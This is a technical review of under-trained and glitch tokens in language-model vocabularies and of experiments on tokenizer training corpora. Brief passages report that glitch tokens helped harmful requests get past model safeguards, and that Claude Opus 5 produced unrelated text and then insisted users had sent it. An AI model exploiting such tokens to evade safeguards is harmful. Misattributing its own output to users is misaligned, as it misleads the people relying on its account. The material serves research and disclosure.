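Token counts do not reveal under-trained tokens. People first noticed these tokens by accident, when a model failed at a task as easy as repeating a word. Researchers have since tested entire vocabularies, but their results differ widely. One test confirms fewer than 1% of tokens as under-trained in most models, while another flags more than 10%.

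Much of the gap comes from what the tests measure. A glitch token is one that a model handles wrongly in a behavioural test. The cause may be too little training on the token, but it may also be a hard task or a confusing prompt. Many papers treat "glitch token" and "under-trained token" as synonyms, so it matters whether anyone showed that each reported token was rare in training.

### Reports of single strings

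In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published a blog post about a group of tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat. The best known was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat it, the model answered "distribute".

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit member who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. Every post carries its author's name, so a few prolific counters could make their usernames frequent in the tokenizer corpus. Another username from the same forum, " TheNitromeFan", also became a token. Token IDs in GPT-2's vocabulary follow the order of the merges, and " TheNitrome" has the ID 42,089 while " TheNitromeFan" has 42,090. BPE therefore created the full username in the merge right after the shorter string, so the shorter token is almost never used.

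OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers could only suspect under-training in that model. Better evidence came from GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, two open models that use GPT-2's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found signs of under-training in the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in both models, and both failed to repeat the token. GPT-2 itself did not fail their test on this token, so the same vocabulary entry can cause failures in one model but not in another.

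Land and Bartolo also tested closed models on the repetition task, disguising it as a request to reformat a Python list of "passwords" and copy every string exactly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on strings such as " ForCanBeConverted", "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". They either replaced the string with something else and then failed to distinguish the original from the wrong copy, or began repeating text.

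GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, so its problem strings differ too. Several seem to come from Chinese advertising, including " 天天中彩票APP", the name of an app that promises a lottery win every day. The single character 頃 appeared to make the model end its output. Here too, Land and Bartolo could examine only the model's behaviour and tokenizer, not its embeddings.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, and its weights are public. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) examined the model's output table, which has a row of numbers for each token that the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Miyashita gave each token a score that in effect measures how large its row is. The average score was 9.95, but reserved entries that no text uses scored about 0.63, and a dense cluster of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases scored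 about 0.87. The token 植物百科通, roughly "plant encyclopedia guide", was close to them, and Japanese users had already reported it as a glitch token.

These scores are good evidence that gpt-oss was trained little on the spam phrases. Miyashita did not prompt the model with any of them, so the study does not show how it responds to them. A low score also does not prove a fault, since Miyashita's cutoff marks 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, and some may just be rare words.

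Lennart Finke had used the same open weights a year earlier to argue, in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. If so, some of the strangest entries in the vocabulary did occur in training, and how strange a token looks is a poor guide to whether it is under-trained.

Two reports from 2026 are much weaker evidence about tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites them to show that current models still have glitch tokens. One is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about GPT-6 falling into an endless loop of repeated tokens. *GlitchPatch* does not identify a string that sets off the loop, and models can get stuck in repetition without any unusual token in the input, so under-training is only a guess at the cause.

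The other concerns Claude Opus 5 and ordinary text. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the input was "see the below" with a dash on the next line. Claude replied with text that seemed to belong to somebody else, such as informal questions, stories and transcripts of conversations. When users asked where this text came from, Claude insisted that the users had sent it. *What Claude Saw Below* adds that some people suspected a leak of other users' prompts. One reader could not reproduce the behaviour in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website but did so through the programming interface. Another reproduced it about 70% of the time.

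*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, followed this up with more than 1,300 calls to the model. A message of three hyphens, which marks a section break in the formatting language Markdown, drew replies averaging 1,326 tokens, many of them complete stories or essays. Replies to two hash signs, which open a Markdown heading, averaged 1,849 tokens. Two hyphens have no such role, and Claude replied to them that the message looked empty. The HTML tag for a horizontal line did not trigger the long replies either.

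A rare token probably doesn't explain this pattern, because hyphens and hash signs are among the most common symbols in program documentation and the effect depended on the surrounding conversation. With no instructions from the developer, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 out of 12 calls. When the blogger added a line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user, the count fell to 0 out of 24. In another trial, the input broke off after "layout: post", the start of a web page's settings, and Claude continued the last word with "_id:". Claude apparently treated the message as an unfinished document, and this behaviour has no known connection to the tokenizer.

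### How missing training shows in the weights

Single reports depend on somebody finding the right string by chance. Land and Bartolo wanted to find under-trained tokens without trying every vocabulary entry, so they looked for signs of missing training in the embedding tables.

An undertrained token can be recognised in the input embedding matrix by a row that stays close to its small starting values or to zero. It is harder to recognise in the output matrix, because training changes every output row at every step, including the rows of tokens that never occur.

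To predict the next token, the model turns the preceding text into a vector *h*. The score of token *i* is the dot product of *h* with the token's output row *e*ᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities *p*ᵢ. In its simplest form, a training step then changes each row by

change in *e*ᵢ = *η* (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *h*

where *η* is the step size and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. If a token never comes next, *y*ᵢ is always 0, and each step subtracts a small multiple of *h* from its row. All the unseen tokens go through the same series of *h* vectors, and their probabilities are similarly tiny. Their rows therefore drift in the same direction, away from the average *h*. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction gives the model an easy way to rule out all such tokens at once.

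Their indicator for the output side measures how closely a row points in that direction. It needs some tokens that are certainly unused, such as reserved entries or padding rows. Averaging the output rows of *n* such tokens gives a reference vector *u*:

*u* = (1 ÷ *n*) Σ *e*ⱼ

The cosine distance between a token's row and the reference is then

distance = 1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) ÷ (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose that rows had only two numbers and the reference was (3, 4). A token with the row (6, 8) points the same way and has a distance of 0. The row (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which is still suspicious, while (4, −3) is at right angles to the reference and has a distance of 1.

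For the input side, the indicator is just the length of the input row:

norm = √(sum of the squares of its numbers)

A row with a small norm suggests an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo prefer the norm for models with separate input and output tables because it requires no list of unused tokens. For models that use one table for both (tied embeddings), including GPT-2 and Gemma, they use the cosine distance. They also tried subtracting various components shared by all rows before computing the distance, but this brought no consistent improvement on the models they compared.

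Both indicators depend on training details that developers often don't report. The first version of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output-side indicator. Version 1.7 was trained with it, and its input rows for unseen tokens are close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models, weight decay applies only to the rows that a training step uses, so the rows for unseen tokens never shrink to zero, although their low norm still identifies them.

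### From suspicious embeddings to failed repetition

A suspicious embedding doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, so Land and Bartolo added a behavioural check. They first set aside tokens that a prompt cannot test properly. Some consist of incomplete characters, and others are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. To find the unreachable ones, they converted each token to text and checked whether the tokenizer turned that text back into the same token. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand failed this test, and all of them looked untrained.

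They ranked the remaining tokens by the indicator and tested the most suspicious 2%, using three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible:

- The prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives about twenty examples with the token in question, and leaves the last output blank.
- An assistant explains what phrases mean and begins each answer by quoting the phrase. The prompt asks for the meaning of the token and stops where the quotation would begin.
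- The token appears over and over with nothing in between.

The model generates three tokens for each of three prompts, and Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if the model gives the right token a probability below 1% at all nine positions. This test is very lenient for the model, because a token passes if it gets a probability of 5% at just one position, although the model would nearly always write something else.

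The researchers checked the whole procedure on OLMo, whose public training data let them compare the indicators with how often each token occurred. The two were strongly correlated over ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo v1.7, instead of only the most suspicious 2%, and confirmed 191 failures. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, would have found 175 of them (92%).

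This is the most direct evidence that lack of training causes failed repetition, because it connects training counts, embeddings and behaviour in one model. But a well-trained token can also fail the test. In AI21's Jamba model, the marker that opens a text clearly had plenty of training, yet the highest probability Jamba gave it in the test was about one in a hundred million. The marker occurs only at the start of inputs, so the model never learned to produce it. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that passed the test but still caused errors in other prompts.

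The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published their tokenizer corpus, which let Land and Bartolo trace some of the model's under-trained tokens to their origin. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated placeholder Latin text to show how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from one file of solutions to a word game. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one repetitive file can put its strings into the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

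### One tokenizer in several models

Land and Bartolo confirmed that every model they examined had such tokens, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Several of the models share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, so comparing their results provides a natural experiment on mismatch.

| Tokenizer | Model | Parameters | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
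| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | 49 | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | 200 | 0.40% |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the same corpus used to train their tokenizer. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on other data. Comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo gives a ratio of 18, but GPT-NeoX is almost three times as large as OLMo. Pythia is a better comparison because it is about the same size as OLMo, and the ratio is still 13.

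The few tokens that fail in the matched models are mostly leftovers of the kind the toy tokenizer produced with "new". They include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are fragments of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". In OLMo, many of the additional failures are combinations of punctuation marks, which suggests its developers collected or cleaned their text differently.

Other differences between Pythia and OLMo could have contributed. OLMo's weight decay shrinks unseen input rows almost to zero, while Pythia's leaves them unchanged, so an equally rare token may be harder for OLMo to recognise. Land and Bartolo mention weight decay as a possible influence and know of no recent experiment that isolates it. The tokenizer software had also changed. OLMo's tokenizer contains over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which the model had evidently seen in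 training. One of OLMo's developers traced the problem in part to a software library update. Those tokens are not among the 178, but they show that an update can change how the same vocabulary splits text.

Even so, a thirteenfold gap is hard to explain unless the training data contributed to it, especially since the strings OLMo mishandles are known to be rare in its corpus.

The comparison within the GPT-2 group is weaker. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, which Land and Bartolo think is probably because its training data was further from the tokenizer's. But GPT-J is also four times as large, and it has separate input and output tables where GPT-2 has one, so Land and Bartolo had to choose its candidates with a different indicator. The count can also differ by a factor of about four between models from the same developer with the same tokenizer. Gemma 2B had 3,161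 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, while Cohere's Command R had 306 and the larger Command R+ had 75.

The study's highest failure rates came from models that used an extended version of another developer's tokenizer. For Qwen1.5, Alibaba added about 50,000 tokens to OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, and 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested in the 32-billion-parameter version failed. Because more than four-fifths of the candidates failed, the 2% cutoff probably left many other failing tokens untested, so the true number is likely to be higher. The failures included tokens inherited from OpenAI, such as " ForCanBeConvertedToF", and tokens added by Alibaba, such as archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text.

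Careless preprocessing also produced some of these tokens. The vocabulary of 01.AI's Yi 9B includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as "\n", so the extra "n" probably comes from line breaks that the developers processed incorrectly in the tokenizer corpus. Mistral's models have many under-trained tokens that end in a carriage return, a character that some systems put at the end of each line and that developers often remove from training text. In such cases, the tokenizer and the model may have been trained on different strings even though the text came from the same documents.

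### Tests that start from the model's answers

Land and Bartolo's indicators are designed to detect one cause of failure, a token's rarity in the model's training data. Other researchers look for failures in the model's behaviour. This lets them find failures unrelated to rarity, but does not identify the cause.

The obvious way to test a whole vocabulary is to ask a model to repeat every token in it. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this test and reports that it typically took more than a week per vocabulary. The paper's tool, GlitchHunter, saves time by searching for clusters in the embedding table, where glitch tokens tend to lie close together.

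Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, avoid assumptions about the embeddings and search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

entropy = −Σ *p* log2 *p*

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. A model that gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. If it divides its prediction evenly among 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 10 bits. GlitchMiner uses the model's gradients to estimate which nearby tokens would raise the entropy further, tests those, and continues from there. In experiments on ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods.

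Looking for high entropy is a sensible way to find tokens that a model doesn't recognise, but it could miss tokens for which the model gives a wrong answer with high probability. If GPT-3 had given "distribute" a probability close to 1, the entropy would have been low.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* also counted how often glitch tokens occur in real collections of text, and found that they made up more than 2% of the tokens. The paper treats this as a reason to take the problem seriously. It is also a reason to doubt that all of these tokens are under-trained. Strings this frequent in ordinary data should be common in a model's training data too, unless that corpus is very unusual, so some of them probably fail for another reason.

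### GlitchQuiz

The broadest of these tests is GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) present as a safety tool in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. In their experiments, glitch tokens helped harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, and the effect carried over to other models with other tokenizers. They reported their findings to nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. After the team edited the embeddings of the glitch tokens, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 96.36% to 2.87%. This suggests that the embeddings were at least part of the problem, but it does not show why they were bad.

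GlitchQuiz has three tasks. The scoring rules below are the ones Tang and colleagues used in *GlitchPatch* to test every entry in ten vocabularies.

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | The same bytes exactly |
| Spelling | Write the string one character at a time | All characters in the right order |
| Length | Count the characters | The right number |

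A token is a glitch token if it fails any of the three tasks, and normal otherwise. The model always gives its most probable answer, in at most 64 tokens.

The two approaches give very different counts for Llama. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* reports that 22,026 tokens, or 17.2%, failed in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary. The second model is a later version tuned for conversation, but that alone can hardly explain a fortyfold difference.

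The additional tasks account for about half of the 22,026 flagged tokens. Of these, 5,447 failed only the length task, and another 4,846 passed repetition but failed spelling. The remaining 11,733 failed repetition, which is still 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed.

Their 2% cutoff is probably not the main reason for the difference. In OLMo, testing the entire vocabulary added only 16 tokens to the 175 found with the cutoff. The tokens they excluded cannot explain much either. They tested 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which is 2% of 127,000, so they must have excluded about 1,250 of its 128,256 entries. GlitchQuiz includes such entries, but even if all of them failed, more than 10,000 other failures would remain.

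The largest factor is probably how strict the tests are. Suppose that a model, when asked to repeat a token, gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a version without the leading space 60%. The token fails GlitchQuiz, which requires the model's most probable answer to match the token exactly, but passes Land and Bartolo's test, which has a threshold of 1%. Their prompts also contain many examples of the string, whereas GlitchQuiz gives a plain instruction. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop the space after a quotation mark even with normal tokens, so they varied the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts.

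### Spelling errors in well-trained tokens

A model can use a token correctly and still be unable to spell it. Since an embedding does not list a token's letters, the model has to learn them indirectly, from texts that spell the word out, break it across lines or misspell it so that the tokenizer splits it differently. A common word may occur millions of times as a single token but rarely in a form that reveals its letters. The model would then learn a good embedding for the word's meaning but little about its spelling.

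Counting characters adds another difficulty, since the model must know the letters and also keep count of them. Tang and colleagues argue in *GlitchPatch* that most length failures come from particular tokens rather than a general inability to count, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the task. This argument is not very convincing, because a model that counts badly could still pass on tokens of three or four characters and fail on tokens of twelve. The limit of 64 output tokens may also cause failures on long strings, since a model that writes a separator after every letter could need about 80 tokens to spell a string of 40 characters.

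Results for models of different sizes also suggest that GlitchQuiz partly measures a model's ability. In Llama 3.1 70B, 15,878 tokens failed, 28% fewer than in the 8B version. Meta trained both models with the same tokenizer and the same mix of data, so each token is equally rare for both. Under-training could still explain part of the difference, because a larger model may learn more from a few occurrences of a token, but it could not explain the difference for tokens that never occur in the training data.

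Repeating the comparison that Land and Bartolo made with OLMo, by looking up how often each failing token occurred in training, would settle this. But all ten models in *GlitchPatch* come from companies that keep their training data private. Until someone runs GlitchQuiz on a model with open data, its results are best read as a list of strings that a model handles unreliably. That list probably includes the under-trained tokens along with many others.

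### The last entries in the vocabulary

Besides matching the two corpora, developers can avoid some under-trained tokens by changing how they choose the vocabulary's tokens. BPE adds the most frequent pairs first, so the last tokens added to a large vocabulary are the rarest and the most likely to be under-trained.

In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) at the Indian AI company Krutrim tested another way to fill the end of the vocabulary. They designed a tokenizer for English, program code and 22 Indian languages, with 200,000 entries. The first 180,000 come from ordinary BPE merges within words. After that, merges can also cross spaces, so any of the last 20,000 entries can be a common phrase such as "in the morning". For comparison, they trained a standard BPE tokenizer on the same corpus, which has the same first 180,000 entries but fills the rest with more parts of words.

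They trained a one-billion-parameter model with each tokenizer. To find tokens that were likely to be under-trained, they adapted Land and Bartolo's cosine indicator. They added dummy tokens that never occur in the training data and averaged their embeddings to get a reference vector. They then took the tokens closest to this vector, in sets ranging from the nearest 10 to the nearest 400, and counted how many belonged to the last 20,000 entries. The tokenizer with phrases had far fewer of these late entries among its closest tokens.

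After 180,000 merges, the word fragments not yet in the vocabulary are rare, but many phrases made of common words are still frequent. Adding phrases therefore gives the model more occurrences to learn from than adding another 20,000 word fragments would.

But a list of the nearest 400 tokens always contains 400 tokens, no matter how well trained they are, so if fewer come from the end of the vocabulary, more must come from the rest. The count shows that the phrases were better trained than the fragments they replaced, but it does not measure how many tokens are under-trained in either model. Rana and colleagues also did not ask the models to repeat any of the tokens, so the listed tokens are candidates for under-training and not confirmed glitch tokens.

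A mismatch between the two corpora may have made the standard tokenizer look worse. Text in the scripts of the Indian languages made up about 59% of the tokenizer corpus in bytes, but Indian-language text supplied only 20% of the tokens in the model corpus. Part of this gap arises because these scripts use more bytes per character than English. The rest is a real difference in the mix of languages, which would give the model even less training on rare fragments of Indian-language words than their place in the vocabulary suggests. The advantage of phrases might be smaller if the model corpus were closer to the tokenizer's.

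## Training identical models with different tokenizers

Pythia and OLMo share a tokenizer but differ in more than their training text. To remove the other differences, researchers fix the architecture, model corpus and length of training, then train the model several times, changing only the text from which the tokenizer learned its merge rules. Any differences between the finished models come from the tokenizer corpus, apart from random variation between training runs and the side effects described in the first section.

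Earlier work had compared tokenizers more broadly. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust et al., 2021) studied why multilingual models do worse than monolingual ones. According to Lesci and colleagues' summary, it found that a tokenizer made for the language closes much of that gap. *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training* (Ali et al., 2024) varied the algorithm and vocabulary size while holding the rest of training fixed, and *TokSuite* later compared 14 existing tokenizers. The last two studies, both controlled, covered English and at most four other languages.

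### 54 tokenizers and 31 languages

In October 2026 Meister and colleagues published a much larger experiment, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. They built 52 of the tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, and took the other two from Mistral Nemo and Llama 3. For each tokenizer they trained a model with 1.27 billion parameters on 9.2 billion tokens from the same 25 GB corpus. English web text makes up 37% of this corpus, Russian 18%, and another 29 languages together about 15%. The rest is mathematics and code. Some of the languages have very little text, such as Tamil with 17 MB and Catalan with 14 MB.

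The test set was FLORES+, which has the same sentences in many languages. To measure random variation, the models for five of the tokenizers were retrained with different random seeds. This typically changed the bits per byte (BPB) for a single language by 0.0023, and the average over all 31 languages by 0.0012.

Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variation in BPB, so they compared tokenizers only within each language. In all 31 languages, BPB varied more between tokenizers than between random seeds. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

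BPB also varied more between tokenizers in languages with less text in the model corpus (correlation −0.52). This suggests that the tokenizer matters most for these languages, but random variation between seeds is also larger in them and could account for part of the pattern. Many of them also use non-Latin scripts. Using a non-Latin script explained more of the differences between languages (17%) than share of the model corpus did (8%), and 31 languages are too few to separate the two effects.

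### Leaving a language out of the tokenizer corpus

To find out what a language loses when the tokenizer has never seen it, Meister and colleagues built four tokenizers that differ only in the languages of their tokenizer corpus. One learned from English, one from the six languages with the most text in the model corpus, one from the top 21, and one from all 31. The model corpus always contained all 31 languages. For each language they calculated

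exclusion penalty = average BPB with the tokenizers that omit it − average BPB with the tokenizers that include it

Only the broadest of the four tokenizers covers Korean, for example, so the Korean penalty is the average result of the three models whose tokenizers lack Korean minus the result of the one whose tokenizer includes it. All four tokenizers cover English, so the English comparison uses another tokenizer, whose corpus contained no English web text.

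The penalty was positive for all 31 languages. Chinese had by far the largest, at 0.264, followed by Korean at 0.088. The average Chinese test sentence is 124 bytes long, so the penalty adds about 33 bits to its loss. Chinese is an extreme case because it has thousands of characters, and a tokenizer trained only on English has to split most of them into bytes. The Chinese figure also depends on a single model, since the other three tokenizers all include Chinese. The average penalty for the 30 languages other than English is 0.033, or 0.025 without Chinese.

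As the first section explained, the models also trained on less text in an omitted language, typically 82% as much. Meister and colleagues trained models with the same tokenizer on different amounts of text and estimated that average BPB falls by 0.019 to 0.040 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the amount of text. The logarithm of 0.82 is −0.20, so losing 18% of the text should raise BPB by roughly 0.004 to 0.008, which is 15% to 30% of the average penalty without Chinese. The estimates come from changes in the total amount of text, and losing text in one small language could raise BPB more, but lost text seems unlikely to explain most of the penalty.

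Part of the penalty may also affect languages that the tokenizer was trained on. When Meister and colleagues widened the tokenizer corpus from six languages to 31, BPB improved in 30 of the 31, including at least five of the original six. This is possibly because the 25 added languages now took fewer tokens, so the same token budget covered more text in every language.

Smaller languages tended to have larger penalties, but this correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant. It was stronger (−0.63) and significant among the 15 languages that two of the four tokenizers omitted. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that omitting a language does harm, but weaker evidence that the harm is greatest for small languages.

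### The tokenizer corpus compared with other choices

Meister and colleagues also made 25 comparisons between pairs of tokenizers that differ in one design choice. The table below shows some of the results as changes in BPB. The last column uses held-out text with the same mix of languages as the model corpus, so English and Russian dominate it.

| Change to the tokenizer | Average over 31 languages | Text like the model corpus |
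|---|---|---|
| Learn from English only | +0.0386 | +0.0332 |
| Use UnigramLM instead of BPE | +0.0323 | +0.0199 |
| Learn from the top 6 languages only | +0.0202 | +0.0003 |
| Use parity-aware BPE | +0.0200 | +0.0086 |
| Learn from mostly program code | +0.0189 | +0.0153 |
| Learn from the top 21 languages only | +0.0121 | +0.0006 |
| Split text only at spaces | +0.0049 | +0.0078 |
| Separate every punctuation mark | +0.0048 | +0.0054 |

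Of the 25 differences in the middle column, 18 are at least 0.0033, the minimum needed to stand out from random variation. The largest came from training the tokenizer on English only. English-only training also raised BPB under two other sets of pre-tokenization rules, by 0.0307 and 0.0238. Those two tokenizers had a defect that left some byte values out of the vocabulary. Repairing the same defect in another tokenizer raised BPB slightly, so the defect probably made these two increases smaller than they would otherwise have been.

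UnigramLM, which starts from a long list of candidate tokens and removes the least useful ones, did almost as well. Meister and colleagues give this result little weight because the software they used for UnigramLM performs worse than the original version.

Developers could easily miss this kind of mismatch. With the two tokenizers trained on 6 and 21 languages, BPB hardly changed on text like the model corpus, so a team that watched only this figure would conclude that the narrower tokenizers were just as good. But the average over 31 languages, which counts Tamil as much as English, got clearly worse.

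These results also help show whether token counts predict a model's quality. When Meister and colleagues measured nine properties of each tokenizer separately in every language, they could predict which of two tokenizers would have the better average BPB 89% of the time, compared with 74% when they used one value per property for the whole tokenizer. However, the number of bytes per token was much less closely related to BPB once they accounted for the amount of training text. Some earlier findings in favour of longer tokens may therefore reflect the benefit of training on more text within the same token budget.

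### Giving small languages more of the tokenizer corpus

Meister and colleagues found that giving a language a larger share of the tokenizer corpus did harm, although the harm from leaving it out would suggest a benefit.

For five tokenizers, the researchers gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares of the tokenizer corpus, instead of shares proportional to the available text. Average bits per byte got worse in all five cases, by between 0.003 and 0.018, for the 15 languages with the smallest original shares, which the change should have helped most.

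They also tried a more extreme version in which the languages with the least text in the model corpus received the largest shares of the tokenizer corpus, with Tamil receiving the most. They adjusted the length of training so that every model read about the same amount of text. Tamil's BPB rose by 0.267, more than any other language's, and languages with less text in the model corpus generally had larger increases (a correlation of −0.59). They then assigned the same shares to languages at random, twice, and found no significant pattern of this kind either time.

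All these models were trained on the model corpus two to three times over. Such repetition is common for small languages because they have little text, but it might have exaggerated the effect. Meister and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a larger corpus of the same composition, training the model on each document only once. The table shows how much BPB rose when small languages received the largest shares.

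| Language | Repeated text | No repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | about 0 |
| Korean | +0.047 | about 0 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Without repetition, about half of Tamil's increase remained, and smaller languages no longer had larger increases. The largest increase was now in Chinese (+0.14), whose share of the tokenizer corpus had shrunk. Tamil also got worse, although it had more tokenizer data.

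### Why more tokens can make predictions worse

Fragmentation and under-trained tokens may explain this result. The extra tokenizer data reduced fragmentation in Tamil, where the number of tokens per word fell to 38% of its previous value. But the model corpus still contained very little Tamil, and the model now had to learn many long Tamil tokens from it. With the old tokenizer, the same text would have contained fewer distinct tokens, all short, with many more examples of each.

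Meister and colleagues suspect that the model corpus had too little text in these languages to train the embeddings of the added tokens. They also suggest that repetition makes this worse, because a long token occurs in few different contexts and a model trained on those contexts several times may overfit the token's embedding to them. They present both as conjectures, and their own checks only partly support them.

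They counted how often each Tamil token had occurred in training. Of the tokens in the Tamil test sentences, 2.6% had occurred ten times or fewer, compared with almost none under the original tokenizer. Rare tokens were harder to predict. Among tokens of 15 to 19 bytes, the model's loss was 1.13 bits per byte on those that had occurred at most 100 times and 0.54 on those that had occurred more than 1,000 times. But tokens this rare make up so little of the text that they could explain at most 13.6% of Tamil's increase.

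Most of the increase was spread across the rest of the vocabulary. Even tokens that exist in both tokenizers, and that the two models had seen about equally often, took 1.61 times as many bits with the new one. This comparison may not be quite fair, because adding longer tokens changes where a short token occurs. In the toy example, "est" forms part of "newest" until the last merge rule gives "newest" its own token. After that, "est" occurs only in rarer words, which are harder to predict with any tokenizer. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a few hardly trained tokens cause the whole increase.

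A third possibility is that the model had fewer Tamil tokens to learn from, since the new tokenizer turned the same text into fewer tokens. To test this, Meister and colleagues added Tamil text until the number of Tamil tokens matched the original. The increase in BPB fell from 0.267 to 0.181. But the model with the original tokenizer also improved by 0.052 with the added text, so the gap between the two was still 0.233, and a shortage of Tamil tokens explains little of it.

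The case for under-training is stronger when the model corpus contains no text in a language. Four of the 54 tokenizers were trained on a web collection with many more languages than the 31 in the model corpus. Meister and colleagues compared each with a similar tokenizer trained only on those 31. On 183 languages outside the model corpus, average BPB was worse with the broader tokenizer in all four cases, by 0.20 to 0.42. The broader tokenizers have tokens for these languages, but those tokens almost never appeared in the model's training data. This matches the reversal in *TokEval*, where splitting text in an unseen language into more pieces was associated with better predictions.

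A language can therefore do worse with too much tokenizer data as well as with too little. Meister and colleagues recommend starting with each language's share of the tokenizer data in proportion to its available text, then testing any changes to those shares.

Their results may not apply to larger models, because they tested only one architecture, mostly at one size and with one vocabulary size. Nearly all the evidence is about prediction. The models scored close to chance on several multiple-choice tests, so the experiment shows little about how the differences in BPB relate to a model's answers.

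### Different kinds of English

Changing the tokenizer corpus has much less effect when all the texts are in one language. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained BPE tokenizers on PubMed medical abstracts, Wikipedia, Twitter posts and a mixture of other sources, each with about 1.5 billion words of English. For each tokenizer, they then trained a separate BERT model with 110 million parameters on 750 million tokens of the mixed text. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and researchers mostly use it to classify text.

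The tokenizers differ as one would expect from their training data. The Twitter tokenizer has a single token for "lmao" but splits "precursor" into "prec", "urs" and "or". The PubMed tokenizer keeps "precursor" whole and splits "lmao" into "l", "ma" and "o".

Wegmann and colleagues tested the models on tasks that depend on meaning, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and on tasks that depend on form, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author or which dialect a sentence is in. The meaning tasks include versions with typing errors and dialect grammar. The researchers also varied the pre-tokenization rules and vocabulary size. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores.

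| What they varied | Tasks about meaning | Tasks about form |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer corpus (PubMed, Wikipedia or Twitter) | 76.1 to 76.2 | 62.8 to 63.4 |
| Vocabulary size (500 to 128,000) | 75.6 to 76.6 | 58.7 to 63.6 |
| Pre-tokenization (five options) | 68.3 to 76.6 | 57.2 to 63.4 |

The tokenizer's training corpus mattered least and pre-tokenization mattered most. Much of the range for pre-tokenization comes from one drastic option, using no pre-tokenization rules. Excluding that option, scores range from 75.7 to 76.6 on meaning and from 61.4 to 63.4 on form, still a wider range than for the corpus.

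Of the three tokenizers, the one trained on Twitter, where spelling varies, performed best on tasks about form, as Wegmann and colleagues had expected. On tasks about meaning, the three performed almost equally, although the researchers had expected the Wikipedia tokenizer to do better because Wikipedia's standard spelling should produce more whole-word tokens.

The tokenizers trained on PubMed, Wikipedia and Twitter were all mismatched to some degree, because each source differs from the mixed text used to train the models. The baseline tokenizer for the other comparisons, which was apparently trained on that mixed text, scored 76.6 on meaning and 63.2 on form. Matching the tokenizer to the models' training text may therefore have added about half a point on meaning and nothing on form.

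In a further experiment they trained the models on books and web pages, which matched none of the four tokenizers' training corpora. The choice of tokenizer corpus now made more difference, with scores ranging from 76.6 to 77.8 on meaning and from 62.8 to 64.3 on form. The Twitter tokenizer gave the best score on meaning, which is hard to explain by the similarity of its training text to books and web pages.

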